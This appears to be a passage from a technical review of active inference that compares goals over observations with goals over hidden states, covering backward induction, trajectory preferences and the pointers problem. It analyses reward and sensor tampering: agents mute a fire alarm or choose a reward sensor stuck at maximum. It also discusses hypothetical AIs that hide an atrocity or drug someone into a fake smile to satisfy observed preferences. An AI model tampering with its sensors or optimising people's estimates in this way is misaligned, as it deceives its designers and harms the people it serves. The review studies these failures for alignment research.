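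The way researchers choose between state and outcome preferences may help explain the gap. Torresan and colleagues say that preferences can be over observations when the environment is partially observable and over states when it is fully observable. Researchers who follow this division use state preferences mainly in fully observable tasks, where the two versions agree. Other work, including Waldeck's and *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, uses state preferences in partially observable tasks but reports no results for a matching agent with outcome preferences.

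The closest test comes from outside active inference. Everitt and Hutter simulated an agent that could choose among five ordinary states and four conditions of its reward sensor: accurate, inverted, stuck at the minimum of −3 or stuck at the maximum of 3. A reward-maximising agent always chose the sensor stuck at 3. A second agent tried to infer the true utility function from its rewards, and the researchers barred it from actions that would bias this evidence. Under most settings, this restriction left it only states with an accurate sensor. The experiment shows that an agent that values a reading will corrupt it. It is weaker evidence for the benefit of valuing states, because much of the second agent's behaviour was due to the restriction on its actions.

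A direct test would need an action that, like muting the alarm, changes what the agent observes without changing what the designer cares about. A maze where no action alters the sensors could still show differences, since the gap can vary between policies there too, but it could miss the most serious ones. The experimenters would also need to record the true state of the environment, because if they measured only how often each agent received its preferred observations, the agent that muted the alarm would look better.

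## Intended end states and backward induction

An agent can also have both kinds of goal at once. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) keep the usual preference distribution over outcomes, c, and add an intended state, h, which is the hidden state in which the agent should finish. The outcome preferences apply at every step. For someone who walks to the station and would rather stay dry, being at the station is the intended state, and feeling rain is an outcome to avoid on the way.

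The agent plans towards h by backward induction, which means reasoning from the goal back to the present. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) traces the technique to the mathematician Zermelo, who used it in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies. Friston and colleagues use a simplified version, which they call inductive planning. It identifies which states can still lead to the goal, ignoring how good or how likely each route is.

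### Working back from the goal

The calculation has four steps:

1. Mark the intended state. The set I₀ contains that state alone.
2. Work backwards. A state belongs to Iₙ₊₁ if some action leads from it to a state in Iₙ with a probability above a small threshold ε.
3. Locate the present. For each set, add up the probability that the agent's current beliefs give to the states in it. The first n at which this total reaches its maximum is the number of steps still to go.
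4. Penalise moves off the path. Any state outside Iₙ₋₁ is ineligible for the next step and gets a high cost.

Suppose a corridor joins rooms S, B, C and G in that order, a cupboard opens off S, and the agent may also stay where it is. If G is the intended state, I₁ contains G and C, I₂ adds B, and I₃ adds S. An agent in S is therefore three steps from G, and its next state has to be in I₂. The only such state it can reach is B, so staying in S or entering the cupboard incurs the cost.

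Backward induction takes little computation because each step back needs only yes-or-no answers. In the paper's example, a maze has 100 locations and five possible moves, and the agent is 12 steps from its target. A planner that compared every 12-move sequence would have to score about 244 million sequences, while the backward pass goes through the table of transitions 12 times.

The agent then averages the cost over its forecast for each action u, and adds the result to the expected free energy:

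H(u) = Σ Q(s | u) × cost(s)

P(u) = softmax(−G(u) − H(u))

H(u) is a cost here, not the entropy written as H[P] in earlier formulas. G is the version with risk over outcomes, so c affects behaviour through G and h affects it through H.

The fire alarm agent with outcome preferences, which muted the alarm, shows what H adds. Suppose its designer keeps those preferences and marks "no fire, alarm working" as the intended state. Extinguishing can reach that state in one step, so every other state is ineligible. If the cost of an ineligible state is −ln 0.001, or 6.908 nats, the scores are:

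| | Extinguish | Mute |
|---|---|---|
| G with outcome preferences | 0.497 | 0.073 |
| H | 1.382 | 6.908 |
| Total | 1.879 | 6.981 |

The agent now fights the fire with probability 0.994, up from 0.40. The penalty is finite, though, so a strong enough outcome preference could still outweigh it. Friston and colleagues describe the penalty only as the logarithm of a small value, and the size of that value determines whether the agent pursues the intended end state or the preferred outcome when the two conflict.

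H also differs from the risk over states because it is a plain average of costs, whereas risk is lower when the forecast is more spread out, all else equal. This property of risk is why some of the agents that Torresan and colleagues trained favoured policies that failed. An intended state is therefore not just a very concentrated state preference, because the agent scores it by a different rule.

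### Pong

The first simulation imitates an experiment from *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022). The experiment connected living neurons in a dish to a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrodes stimulated the cells according to the positions of the ball and paddle, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. After a miss, the cells received either unpredictable noise or no stimulation.

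In the simulated version, the ball moves diagonally around a board of 5 by 6 squares, and the agent observes each square as on or off. After a miss, every square switches at random. The agent's model has 40 hidden states in a fixed loop, and a second factor that moves the paddle left, right or not at all. At first the agent does not know what any state looks like or that it controls a paddle. Its designers helped it by giving the loop 40 states, because a ball that reverses at each wall of this board repeats its path every 40 steps.

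Without intended states, the agent missed the ball for about 150 steps and then produced rallies of up to seven hits. The run lasted 512 steps, or about two minutes of game time. On a harder board of 8 by 4 squares, where the ball travels further sideways and comes back sooner, learning took about twice as long and no rally lasted more than four hits.

Friston and colleagues then marked the states in which the paddle meets the ball as intended states. On the harder board, this second agent had rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently after about three. The comparison is uneven because the results on this board cover about two minutes of the first agent's play and about four of the second's. The second agent's most impressive play came after the period shown for the first.

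The first agent also had no goal of hitting the ball. Friston and colleagues say it avoided misses because the random squares were ambiguous, but this explanation seems incomplete. Under a uniform outcome preference, policies' scores differ only in information gain, so if the agent can predict its own hidden state, a miss scores the same as a hit. Something else must have contributed, perhaps remaining uncertainty about the state or the likelihood matrix. In any case, the simulation compares an agent that has a goal with one that doesn't, so it can't show whether a goal works better when defined over states or over outcomes.

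### The maze

In the maze, the agent observes only whether its current square is white or black, and it prefers white. It first explored for 256 steps, choosing the moves from which it would learn most about the squares, and did not return to familiar squares until it had visited them all. Friston and colleagues then gave it a target square as its intended state.

The agent's route depended on how strongly it preferred white outcomes to black ones. When the log-probability of white exceeded that of black by 1 nat (probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27), the agent took a short cut across one black square. When the difference was 4 nats (0.98 and 0.02), it kept to white squares and reached the target in about 20 steps.

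The stronger preference makes a black square score worse in G. It is also strong enough for the program to delete moves onto black squares before working backwards, so the backward pass finds only white routes. A designer who forbids too many moves could remove the last route, and the backward pass would then never reach the agent's position. Friston and colleagues guarantee success only when the agent can reach the intended state.

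The maze is the clearest case for putting a goal on a hidden state. Its 100 squares produce only two possible outcomes, so no preference over outcomes could single out the target. But Friston and colleagues don't report results for an agent without an intended state in this task, so the maze shows how c and h interact but not how much h improves performance.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The third task is a variant of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Four coloured balls sit on three towers in one of 360 arrangements, and the agent has to rearrange them to match a target. The agent observes 12 positions, each either empty or holding a ball of one of the four colours. It has already learned what each arrangement looks like and which moves are possible.

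Friston and colleagues gave the same 100 problems to two agents that looked only one move ahead, allowing 12 moves for each problem. One agent preferred the outcomes that the target arrangement would produce. Arrangements that resembled the target therefore scored better, and the agent could improve the match move by move. It solved problems of up to four moves but failed at longer ones, presumably because they require moves that temporarily worsen the match. The other agent had the target arrangement as its intended state and solved all 100 problems, including some that needed eight moves or more. Its backward pass could cover 64 moves within milliseconds.

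### Where the improvement comes from

The two agents in the puzzle differ both in where the goal is and in how they plan. A full comparison would have four agents, and Friston and colleagues ran two:

| | Looks one move ahead | Works back from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal over outcomes | Solves problems of up to four moves | Not run |
| Goal over hidden states | Not run | Solves all 100 problems |

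We can roughly predict how the missing agents would perform. Suppose an agent puts nearly all its preferred probability on the target arrangement, divides the rest equally among the others, and looks one move ahead. Unless the target is one move away, every move leads to an arrangement with the same low preferred probability, and so has the same risk over states. The agent would have to wander until it happened to be one move from the target. Moving the goal from outcomes to states, with no other change, would probably have made performance worse.

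An agent with a goal over outcomes should do as well as the best-performing agent if it uses backward induction. Each arrangement produces a unique pattern of 12 readings, so the target's pattern identifies one hidden state. The agent could look up that state and start the backward induction from it. In this puzzle, backward induction therefore seems to account for all the improvement.

Other work also suggests that backward reasoning is separable from intended states. Five months earlier, Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, had described a planner with no intended-state term that evaluates the expected free energy of actions from the last step to the first. They report that this reduces the computation by orders of magnitude, and that their agents behave sensibly in grid worlds even when the designer specifies only a final goal. *Reward Maximisation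 through Discrete Active Inference* shows that any plan that is optimal for reward has to satisfy the backward induction relation. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Friston and colleagues that reinforcement learning cannot explain the behaviour they call intentional. A planner that received a fixed penalty for every step until it reached the target would also find the shortest route.

Guidance also made a large difference in the grid experiment by Torresan and colleagues, where every preference was over hidden states and the agents with a marked route did best. The sets in a backward pass provide similar guidance, since each one specifies where the agent should be next. But the agent computes these sets itself, so nobody has to know a route in advance.

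### Precise beliefs and chosen goals

Friston and colleagues say that inductive planning is suitable only when the agent has precise beliefs about its hidden states and the transitions between them. The earlier maze with cheese, a shock and a cue shows why. If the intended state is being in the arm with the cheese, it is one step away, so every other state is ineligible, including the one at the cue. With a penalty of 6.908 nats for ineligible states, H is 6.908 for visiting the cue and 3.454 for entering an arm blindly, which succeeds half the time. Information from the cue improves G by only 0.693 nats, so the agent enters an arm without checking the cue. Without the intended state, and with balanced preferences for cheese and shock, it would have checked the cue first.

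Uncertain transitions cause a different problem, because the backward pass treats a move that works one time in ten like a move that always works, as long as the threshold ε is below 0.1. H reflects the chance that the next move will fail, but not the chance that later moves will.

Friston and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that an intention is precise by definition, because nobody can intend something without specifying it fairly exactly. They also argue that active inference agents learn precise models, because the agents act to make states and outcomes informative about each other. The second argument works for uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but more learning won't make a slippery floor predictable. Moves had predictable results in all three simulations, and the designers also supplied the transitions in Pong and the maze.

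The experimenters also picked the goal states by hand. They compare this to telling a child what is expected of her. A child has to work out what the words refer to, whereas the experimenters set the relevant entries of h directly, which they could do because they had built the simulations. In a model that had learned its own hidden states, someone would first have to find the ones that correspond to hits.

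### "Sentient" and "intentional"

The paper sorts behaviour into three classes. Reactive behaviour, as in a thermostat, responds to stimuli without anticipating their consequences. Sentient behaviour, which insects might show, comes from planning with a model of what the agent will observe. Intentional behaviour, which mammals might show, adds an intended hidden state. Friston and colleagues define these terms by the structure of the agent's model and leave open whether the same approach could explain conscious experience.

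The word "sentient" was already contentious. Kagan and colleagues had applied it to the cells that played Pong, and *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) describes a widespread negative reaction among scientists. The abstract of the 2023 preprint of *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior* opens by calling sentient behaviour an emergent property of cell cultures. The journal version (Buckley, Friston and colleagues, 2025) is a little more careful, saying that "key definitions" of sentient behaviour "may arise" in them. An Alignment Forum commentary, *refinement of active inference agency ontology*, warns that the labels could annoy many readers and advises them to look at what each kind of agent computes. It also points out that the paper presents goals over hidden states as a fast way to plan, which is a capability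 and has no direct bearing on safety.

The labels don't match the division between outcomes and states either. Friston and colleagues link sentient behaviour to preferences over outcomes and intentional behaviour to preferences over hidden states, but they class KL control, which compares predicted states with preferred ones, as reactive. Preferences over states therefore appear in both the lowest class (reactive) and the highest (intentional).

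They also suggest that the cultured cells were sentient but not intentional, because the cells never played as fluently as the agent with intended states. This inference is weak, since a player can intend to hit the ball and still play badly.

### Later uses

*From pixels to planning* (2024) applies inductive planning to a model that has learned to generate expert play. The intended states are events that bring a reward, and working backward from them ensures that the agent selects paths that lead to them. Since the model could already generate only expert play, the example is weak evidence of how much the backward reasoning adds.

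The scheme has not become standard, even among the researchers who proposed it. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) simulate an agent that has to discover the rule behind a game with three coloured balls. The agent has ordinary outcome preferences, with log-probabilities of 0 for no feedback, 2 for "correct" and −6 for "incorrect", and no intended state.

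The most developed use is a model of how animals transfer what they have learned to new places. Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, simulate a task in which a rodent collects rewards at four places, A, B, C and D, in a repeating order. The places change between blocks of trials, but the order stays the same. The maze has 105 locations and only six floor colours, so the agent cannot recognise a location by its colour alone.

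Their agent has two levels. The upper level learns the cycle of goals, which they call a schema. The lower level has a model of the maze and moves the agent through it. A table called the grounding likelihood links the two levels by giving the probable location of each abstract goal. When the upper level selects B, the agent draws a location from the table and makes it the intended state of the lower level. The cost H then grows with the distance from that location, whereas the original scheme only separates eligible states from ineligible ones.

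The agent fills in the table from experience. When it finds a reward, it greatly strengthens the link between the current goal and its current location, and when it finds none, it slightly strengthens the goal's links to all the other locations. Nobody has to pick the goal states by hand, but the agent needs a reliable reward signal to find them.

Van de Maele and colleagues tested the agents on 40 blocks of 10,000 steps each. An agent that had learned the schema from the first block alone came close to the best possible reward rate on the other 39. An agent that learned the schema during the task also came close. A third agent, which had no schema but had trained on all 40 blocks in advance, matched their average performance but never settled on a solution in three blocks. An agent without a schema that had trained on only half of the blocks did poorly on the rest. All four agents had the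 same lower level with the same kind of intended state, so the results are evidence for schemas but don't show whether goals should be over states or outcomes.

The study also compares H with brain recordings. Some cells in the medial frontal cortex of rodents respond to how far the animal has progressed towards its next goal, whatever that goal is. The expected cost in the model follows a similar pattern once the researchers rescale it. The resemblance is only qualitative, and progress in this model is just distance, which many other planners could also compute.

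In a harder version of the task, the order is A, B, C, B. The agent gets the same reward on both visits to B, but has to go to C after the first and to A after the second. Schema agents with a single state for B struggled, while those whose upper level could hold two states for B performed close to optimally. The lower level's intended state is the same location on both visits, so it cannot distinguish them. The upper level's transition matrix stores the order of the goals, and h holds only the next location.

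## Preferences over whole trajectories

The order A, B, C, B is a property of the whole sequence of visits. An agent can store such an order in its transition matrix, as the schema agents did, or its designer can specify it as a preference over trajectories. Such a preference assigns a probability to each complete sequence of states or outcomes.

Suppose a night guard has to check a building's left and right doors, and tosses a coin to decide where to start. Under plan X he then crosses to the other door, so his path is left-right or right-left. Under plan Y he stays where he is, so his path is left-left or right-right. Under each plan, the two possible paths each have probability one half.

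At each of the two time steps, both plans put the guard at the left door with probability 0.5. A score that sums a separate risk for each step therefore gives X and Y the same total, whatever the preferences are. If the designer's preferred distribution gives each door probability 0.5 at each step, both plans have zero risk, even though Y always leaves one door unchecked.

If the designer now gives 0.45 to each switching path and 0.05 to each staying path, the risk is the KL divergence over paths, which is ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.11 nats for X and ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30 nats for Y. The chain rule splits this risk into one term per step. The first term is zero because both plans match the preference at that step. After a visit to the left door, the preference gives the right door a probability of 0.9, so crossing over adds −ln 0.9 to the risk and staying adds −ln 0.1. A trajectory preference is thus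 a set of preferences about each next step, given the steps before it.

The designer could get the same result by enlarging the state. If each hidden state records both the previous door and the present one, an ordinary preference over the final state again gives 0.11 and 2.30. The schema agents with two states for B used a similar method. So a designer needs a trajectory preference only for facts about the past that the state doesn't record.

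### One target for outcomes and latent variables

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, define an objective over whole sequences from the start. The agent minimises

KL[Q(o, z) ‖ C(o, z)]

where o is the entire sequence of sensory inputs and z stands for everything latent, such as hidden states, model parameters or skills. Perception lowers the divergence by changing beliefs, and action lowers it by changing the inputs. C serves both as the preference and as the model with which the agent interprets its inputs. This revives the problem Bob had when he expected to be hungry, because an agent whose model predicts hunger would also prefer it. Hafner and colleagues let the designer multiply C by a reward factor, which changes the preferred inputs and leaves the model's latent part alone.

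One way to split the divergence is

E[KL[Q(o | z) ‖ C(o)]] − E[ln C(z | o) − ln Q(z)]

The second expectation is a lower bound on the mutual information between inputs and latents, and since it has a minus sign, the agent benefits from raising it. The bound is tight when C(z | o) matches the beliefs that the inputs support. If inputs and latents are independent under C, the bound can't rise above zero. Hafner and colleagues use this to explain why maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which has such a target, explores by varying its actions at random and doesn't seek information. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

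Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reached the same kind of divergence by asking where the information term in expected free energy comes from. They first extended variational free energy to the future in what they consider the natural way, by averaging it over the outcomes the agent expects:

free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln C(o, s)]

An agent that minimises this quantity avoids information. In perception, the complexity term penalises beliefs for moving away from the prior, and here it penalises outcomes that would change beliefs in this way. Subtracting the information gain from this quantity gives the expected free energy, so on this account the drive to explore comes from how the expected free energy is defined, not from minimising free energy.

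They therefore proposed a replacement, the free energy of the expected future:

KL[Q(o, s | π) ‖ C(o, s)]

Here o and s run from the present to the planning horizon. Q is an unbiased model of what will happen and C a biased one of what the agent wants, which avoids the conflation of the two that Champion and colleagues criticised. Once an outcome has arrived, the expression reduces to variational free energy, provided the agent doesn't wish the present were different. One objective can then cover both perception and planning. For a single step it splits into

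E[KL[P(o | s) ‖ C(o)]] − information gain

Agents with this objective do not seem to explore exactly as ordinary active inference agents do. Millidge and colleagues say they will, because the information term is the same, but the first term has changed. It equals the old pragmatic cost minus the ambiguity, so the two terms together equal the risk over outcomes. Suppose an agent has equal preferences for two readings. It can consult a cue that settles a question with two equally likely answers, or look at a device that shows a random reading. Both options produce each reading half the time, so both score zero under the new objective. The expected free energy, however, is zero for the cue and 0.693 nats for the device. Millidge and colleagues do mention that their agent favours states with unpredictable outcomes, and they count this as a further exploratory drive, but the agent learns nothing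 from looking at the device.

The result also depends on how the designer completes the joint target. The joint divergence reduces to risk over outcomes when C uses the forecast's beliefs about states. If C uses the forecast's likelihood matrix instead, the joint divergence is the risk over states, by the identity given earlier. Ambiguity disappears in both cases. In the fire alarm model, an agent with the first target still mutes the alarm (0.073 against 0.172). An agent with the second target gives the same score, 0.833, to extinguishing the fire with or without muting the alarm, so it has no reason to disable the sensor or to keep it.

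Hafner and colleagues instead describe the gap between their objective and expected free energy as the entropy of the inputs. But the formula they label expected free energy uses beliefs formed after the inputs arrive, which makes it the free energy of the future. In both papers, the objective differs from the standard expected free energy by the ambiguity.

The later paper *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) sorts such objectives into two classes. Evidence objectives maximise the average log-preference of future outcomes, and divergence objectives match the distribution of those outcomes to the preferred distribution. A guard who always goes left and then right shows the difference. His average log-preference is ln 0.45, or −0.80, the same as under plan X. His divergence is 0.80 nats, against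 0.11 for X, because he never uses the other acceptable route. Unpredictability may suit a guard, but someone who only wants both doors checked would consider the two plans equally good. The paper also suggests that divergence objectives explain why people offered a 90% bet and a 10% bet often take the worse one about a tenth of the time. This explanation works only if people's preferred distribution happens to have the same proportions as the payoffs, and that match would itself need explaining.

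### When the forecast separates the steps

Although the free energy of the expected future covers sequences, Millidge and colleagues analyse it one step at a time. They assume that preferences at different times are independent and that beliefs about each state depend only on that step's outcome. They write that the similar factorisation in the standard expected free energy "severs the temporal dependencies between time-steps". Wei likewise defines the standard forecast of a sequence as the product of the forecasts for each step. For the guard, that product gives each of the four paths a probability of 0.25 under either plan.

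| Risk in nats | Separate preference for each step | Preference over paths |
|---|---|---|
| Product of per-step forecasts | X 0, Y 0 | X 0.51, Y 0.51 |
| True joint forecast | X 0.69, Y 0.69 | X 0.11, Y 2.30 |

Only the last cell distinguishes the plans. Adding a preference over paths to a standard planner therefore has no effect in this example, because the planner has already discarded the correlation that the preference is about.

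The obvious repair is to use the true joint forecast, which multiplies the transition probabilities along each path:

Q(s₀, …, s_T | a) = b(s₀) × ∏ P(s_t | s_t₋₁, a_t₋₁)

where b is the agent's present belief. Wei examined what this does to expected free energy, keeping separate preferences for each step. The total can then be computed recursively, with a cost for each state and action:

cost(s, a) = E[ln P(s′ | s, a) − ln C(o′, s′)] + E[min over a′ of cost(s′, a′)]

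The minimum is inside the average over the next state s′, so the planner picks the best next action separately for every state it might reach. A real agent could do this only if it saw the state. Wei identifies the recursion as QMDP, a known approximation for POMDPs. QMDP makes an agent overestimate how well it will do and gives it no reason to gather information.

Suppose the agent in the maze with cheese, a shock and a cue likes waiting and reading the cue equally well. A QMDP planner assumes that after one step it will know which arm holds the cheese, whatever it does in the meantime, so it scores waiting as highly as visiting the cue. If the agent waits, it still won't know which arm holds the cheese, and the same reasoning can make it wait again.

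The assumption, however, comes from the minimum and not from the joint forecast alone. An agent that commits to a fixed sequence of actions can average over the true joint distribution without assuming that it will observe anything. The guard's two plans are like this, since he can "cross over" or "stay" without knowing where he is. The difficulty begins when later actions must depend on events, because the planner then has to represent what the agent will know at each point.

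### Planning as inference over sequences

de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, treat states, outcomes and actions as unobserved sequences, and planning as inference about all of them at once. The designer supplies a preference over future states, though they also give a version for preferences over outcomes. Like the message-passing algorithm described earlier, their method adds epistemic priors to the generative model. One of these priors favours action sequences with a wide spread of possible states, another favours states with predictable outcomes, and a third favours outcomes that would teach the agent about its model's parameters. The best distribution over action sequences u is

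Q(u) ∝ exp(−P(u) − G(u) − B(u))

where P is the cost of departing from habitual plans, G is the expected free energy, and B is a complexity cost that reflects the limits of the agent's inference. De Vries and colleagues value this form because an agent could interrupt the inference at any time and still have a usable plan, whereas a tree search has to cover a number of action sequences that grows combinatorially with the horizon.

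In a distribution over action sequences, each sequence is still fixed in advance. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) keeps actions and future states in one joint distribution, from which the agent can work out what to do in each state it may reach. Control engineers call such a plan closed-loop. Sophisticated Inference, an earlier extension of active inference, gets closed-loop plans from a tree search that branches over the outcomes the agent might observe and the beliefs it would then hold.

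Their test was a maze with five locations in a ring, two of which might be the goal. A cue shows which one it is, then drops the agent at a random place in the ring. A knob controls how reliably the agent can move. At low settings, moves tend to send it to a safe sink worth 0.33, while the correct goal pays 1 and the wrong location costs 1, with the knob at its highest setting in both cases. The planners looked three steps ahead and replanned after every real step. Each ran for 100 episodes:

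| Planner | Values information | Later actions can depend on future states | Visited the cue | Reached the correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | No | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Preferences, corrected for optimism about chance | No | Yes | 0% | 44% |
| Epistemic priors | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% |
| Epistemic priors, actions independent of states | Yes | No | 100% | 1% |
| Standard expected free energy | Yes | No | 55% | 12% |
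| Sophisticated Inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% |

The fourth planner always read the cue and could replan afterwards, but it almost never reached the goal because it could not represent "go to whichever location the cue indicates" while planning. The second planner looks like an instance of Wei's result. Its later actions could depend on the true goal whether or not it had visited the cue, so the cue added nothing to its plans and it guessed. The epistemic priors make up for this by rewarding the visit directly. Sophisticated Inference also adds an information bonus, although its branching already accounts for the value of observations that improve later choices.

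Nuijten and de Vries write their preference as a distribution over state trajectories, but the reward in the maze depends only on the final location and knob setting. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about how plans should respond to events, but little about preferences for particular routes. The agent that de Vries and colleagues sketch also has a desired final state, much like an intended state, and Millidge and colleagues assume independent preferences for each step. None of these papers tests a preference, like the guard's, that only a sequence can satisfy.

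### Preferred paths in the physical theory

In the physical version of active inference, preferences over paths come from a description of how a system moves. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* assigns each path an action, in the physicist's sense, equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. The path of least action is the one the system would follow without random disturbances, and the paper interprets such paths as "the preferred trajectories that characterise a system". The cost of a future is the improbability of its sensory paths, and expected free energy is the expected cost minus the information gained about external paths.

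Unlike the earlier physical account, this one doesn't need a steady state to which the system keeps returning, so it could in principle describe a caterpillar that turns into a butterfly and never turns back. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) adds that expected free energy in this setting is not a bound on surprise, unlike the free energy in the version based on states, so arguments for minimising one don't automatically carry over to the other.

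Like the steady-state account, this one has a drawback for designers, because it treats whatever a system is most likely to do as what it prefers. A robot that circles in a corner because of a faulty wheel is following its most probable path, so it "prefers" circling. The derivation also represents a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on at one moment, an approximation that is accurate only over short times when the dynamics are nonlinear. A rule such as "check both doors before morning" is a different kind of preference, which a designer has to specify explicitly.

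### The cost of specifying and computing a trajectory preference

Writing down a full preference distribution over trajectories is rarely practical. In the nine-square grid that Torresan and colleagues used, four moves give 6,561 sequences of squares, including impossible ones, whereas separate preferences for each step need 36 numbers. Twelve moves among 100 squares give 10²⁴ sequences.

A designer therefore needs a rule that generates the probabilities. Hafner and colleagues give the general form, in which the preference for each input depends on all the inputs before it. If only the most recent input matters, as for the guard, the nine-square grid needs 9 numbers for the first square and 81 for the transitions. The risk is then a sum over transitions, and computing it for a fixed plan takes time proportional to the plan's length. A rule that depends on more of the past takes more computation.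 For example, to prefer visiting every square, the agent has to track which squares it has visited, and the 512 possible sets of visited squares, combined with nine positions, give up to 4,608 states. The designer can also score sequences with a reward function and let C be proportional to its exponential. This doesn't require calculating the normalising constant, which is the same for every plan, but the designer still has to find a reward function that ranks the sequences correctly.

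Finding the best plan is harder than scoring one, especially if the plan has to respond to events. Nuijten and de Vries ran 1,000 optimisation steps to choose each action in their small maze, and leave open whether their method has any computational advantage over tree search.

The designer must also decide what the trajectories consist of. The physical theory puts its cost on sensory paths, Nuijten and de Vries put their preference on states, and Hafner and colleagues use a joint target. The chain rule applies to sequences as it does to single steps. With a shared likelihood, the risk over state trajectories is therefore at least as large as the risk over outcome trajectories, and the difference can again change which plan is best. For example, an agent whose preferred outcome trajectory is a long run of silent nights can get it by muting the fire alarm on the first evening. If two state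 trajectories give every sequence of outcomes the same probability, no preference over outcome trajectories can favour one over the other.

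## The pointers problem

An agent with preferences over hidden states can care about things it never observes, but it will care about what its designer had in mind only if those states represent the right things. John Wentworth raised a similar difficulty about people in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). An AI system must know what a person's values are about to help them get what they value, and Wentworth argued that it is hard even to say what this knowledge would consist of. He called this problem the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI with human values. In this discussion, Wentworth, Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Peter de Blanc write about utility functions and do not mention active inference, so any conclusion about preference distributions needs its own argument.

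### Values over latent variables

Wentworth starts from two observations that seem to conflict. People value the actual state of the world, not their estimate of it. Somebody who wants other people to be happy isn't satisfied if they merely look happy. But people mostly value things like trees, cars and other people, which nobody observes directly. The eye receives light and the brain infers a tree, so the tree is a latent variable in the person's model. Values don't seem to be about a complete physical description of the world either, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

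To make this precise, Wentworth replaces the person with an ideal decision-maker. Its model is a causal graph, a network of variables X with arrows from causes to effects. Its utility function u(X) gives a number to each way the variables could turn out, and it chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here "do" means the agent sets the action directly, so the action is not evidence about whatever usually causes it. The average uses the agent's own model, and u depends mostly on latent variables.

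An AI with a different and more accurate model is supposed to increase the person's utility, but neither the AI nor its designers can read the person's model. They can observe only the person's behaviour and perhaps the brain as a physical system. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in the AI's model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and to say what "correspond" means. It is called the pointers problem because the latent variables feel to the person like pointers to real things rather than parts of a model.

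Watching what the person does can't settle the matter. For any utility function over latent variables, there is one over observations and actions that leads to exactly the same choices:

v(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, do(a)]

Suppose Ann wants a friend to be happy, with utility u = 1 if he is and 0 if he isn't, and believes that 95% of smiling people are happy. She would behave the same way if she instead had a utility v that valued each of his expressions at the probability that he is happy given that expression, so that a smile was worth 0.95. But u and v can favor different actions when someone with a better model acts for her. For example, an AI might know of a drug, unknown to Ann, that fixes the friend's face in a grin and leaves him miserable. Giving him the drug scores 0.95 under v and 0 under u.

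Behaviour also can't show whether a person values things that their choices never affect. Wentworth's example is that he values the happiness of people he will never meet or influence.

### An atrocity that no picture shows

Suppose an AI tries to learn somebody's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. Nobody can inspect a whole world, and the AI has no reason to include the genocide in the pictures unless it already knows that the genocide matters. So the person ranks this world about as highly as a similar one without the genocide. In a few other worlds, the person notices mass graves in a picture of a news broadcast and ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people dislike news about mass graves, and then favour worlds in which the killing stays secret.

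In Wentworth's terms, the AI has optimised the person's estimate of their utility rather than the utility itself. Having the person rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results would solve this if the person were an ideal reasoner with an accurate model and unlimited time. But real people can't trace all the consequences of an action, and their models may give wrong predictions however long they think. Some actions may not fit into their models at all. A premodern thinker, for example, might have had no way to represent genetic engineering.

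Wentworth also notes that his diagnosis assumes there is a true utility from which the person's estimate has diverged, and so that the latent variables refer to something. That is easy to accept for a genocide, but other cases are less clear.

### How the link can fail

The simplest failure is that nothing in the world corresponds to the variable, as when somebody wants ghosts to be happy or has a detailed concept of a perpetual motion machine. Trees, by contrast, share a pattern that even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice, because examining one tree helps to predict what others will be like. Wentworth takes this as evidence that at least some latent variables refer to structures in the world.

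A variable may also refer to something real without the person estimating it. A brain is smaller than the world it models, so Wentworth assumes that it works out the value of a variable only when a question requires it, as a computer program can define an infinite list and calculate only the entries it needs. A person's values can work this way too. If u is the sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … and a decision affects only X₃, the person needs to compare only the possible values of f(X₃). A person can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger, and an AI that searched the person's brain for an estimate of that happiness would find none.

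Finally, the available data may not determine the variable. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth gives the example of paying somebody to etch your name on a plaque that a spacecraft will carry out of the solar system. You would care a great deal if they left your name off, but you might never find out. He had come to the problem through incentives and bets, which don't work when nobody can tell afterwards what happened.

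These failures call for different remedies. More thought would help with the stranger in Mumbai but not with the plaque. A camera in the workshop would settle the plaque case, but it wouldn't help the AI decide what to do about ghosts.

If the AI uses the person's model, its predictions will be as poor as the person's, but if it uses its own, that model may lack the variables the person's utility depends on. Jacob Steinhardt had earlier warned that an AI could learn the wrong values because its model is wrong. Wentworth thinks the problem is more fundamental, because designers can improve the AI's model but can't control the person's.

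### When an agent replaces its own model

Nine years earlier, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described much the same dilemma within a single agent. De Blanc calls the agent's model its ontology. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a better model and its goal no longer has a clear meaning. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics is meant to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can't evaluate its goal until it translates the goal into the new model's terms.

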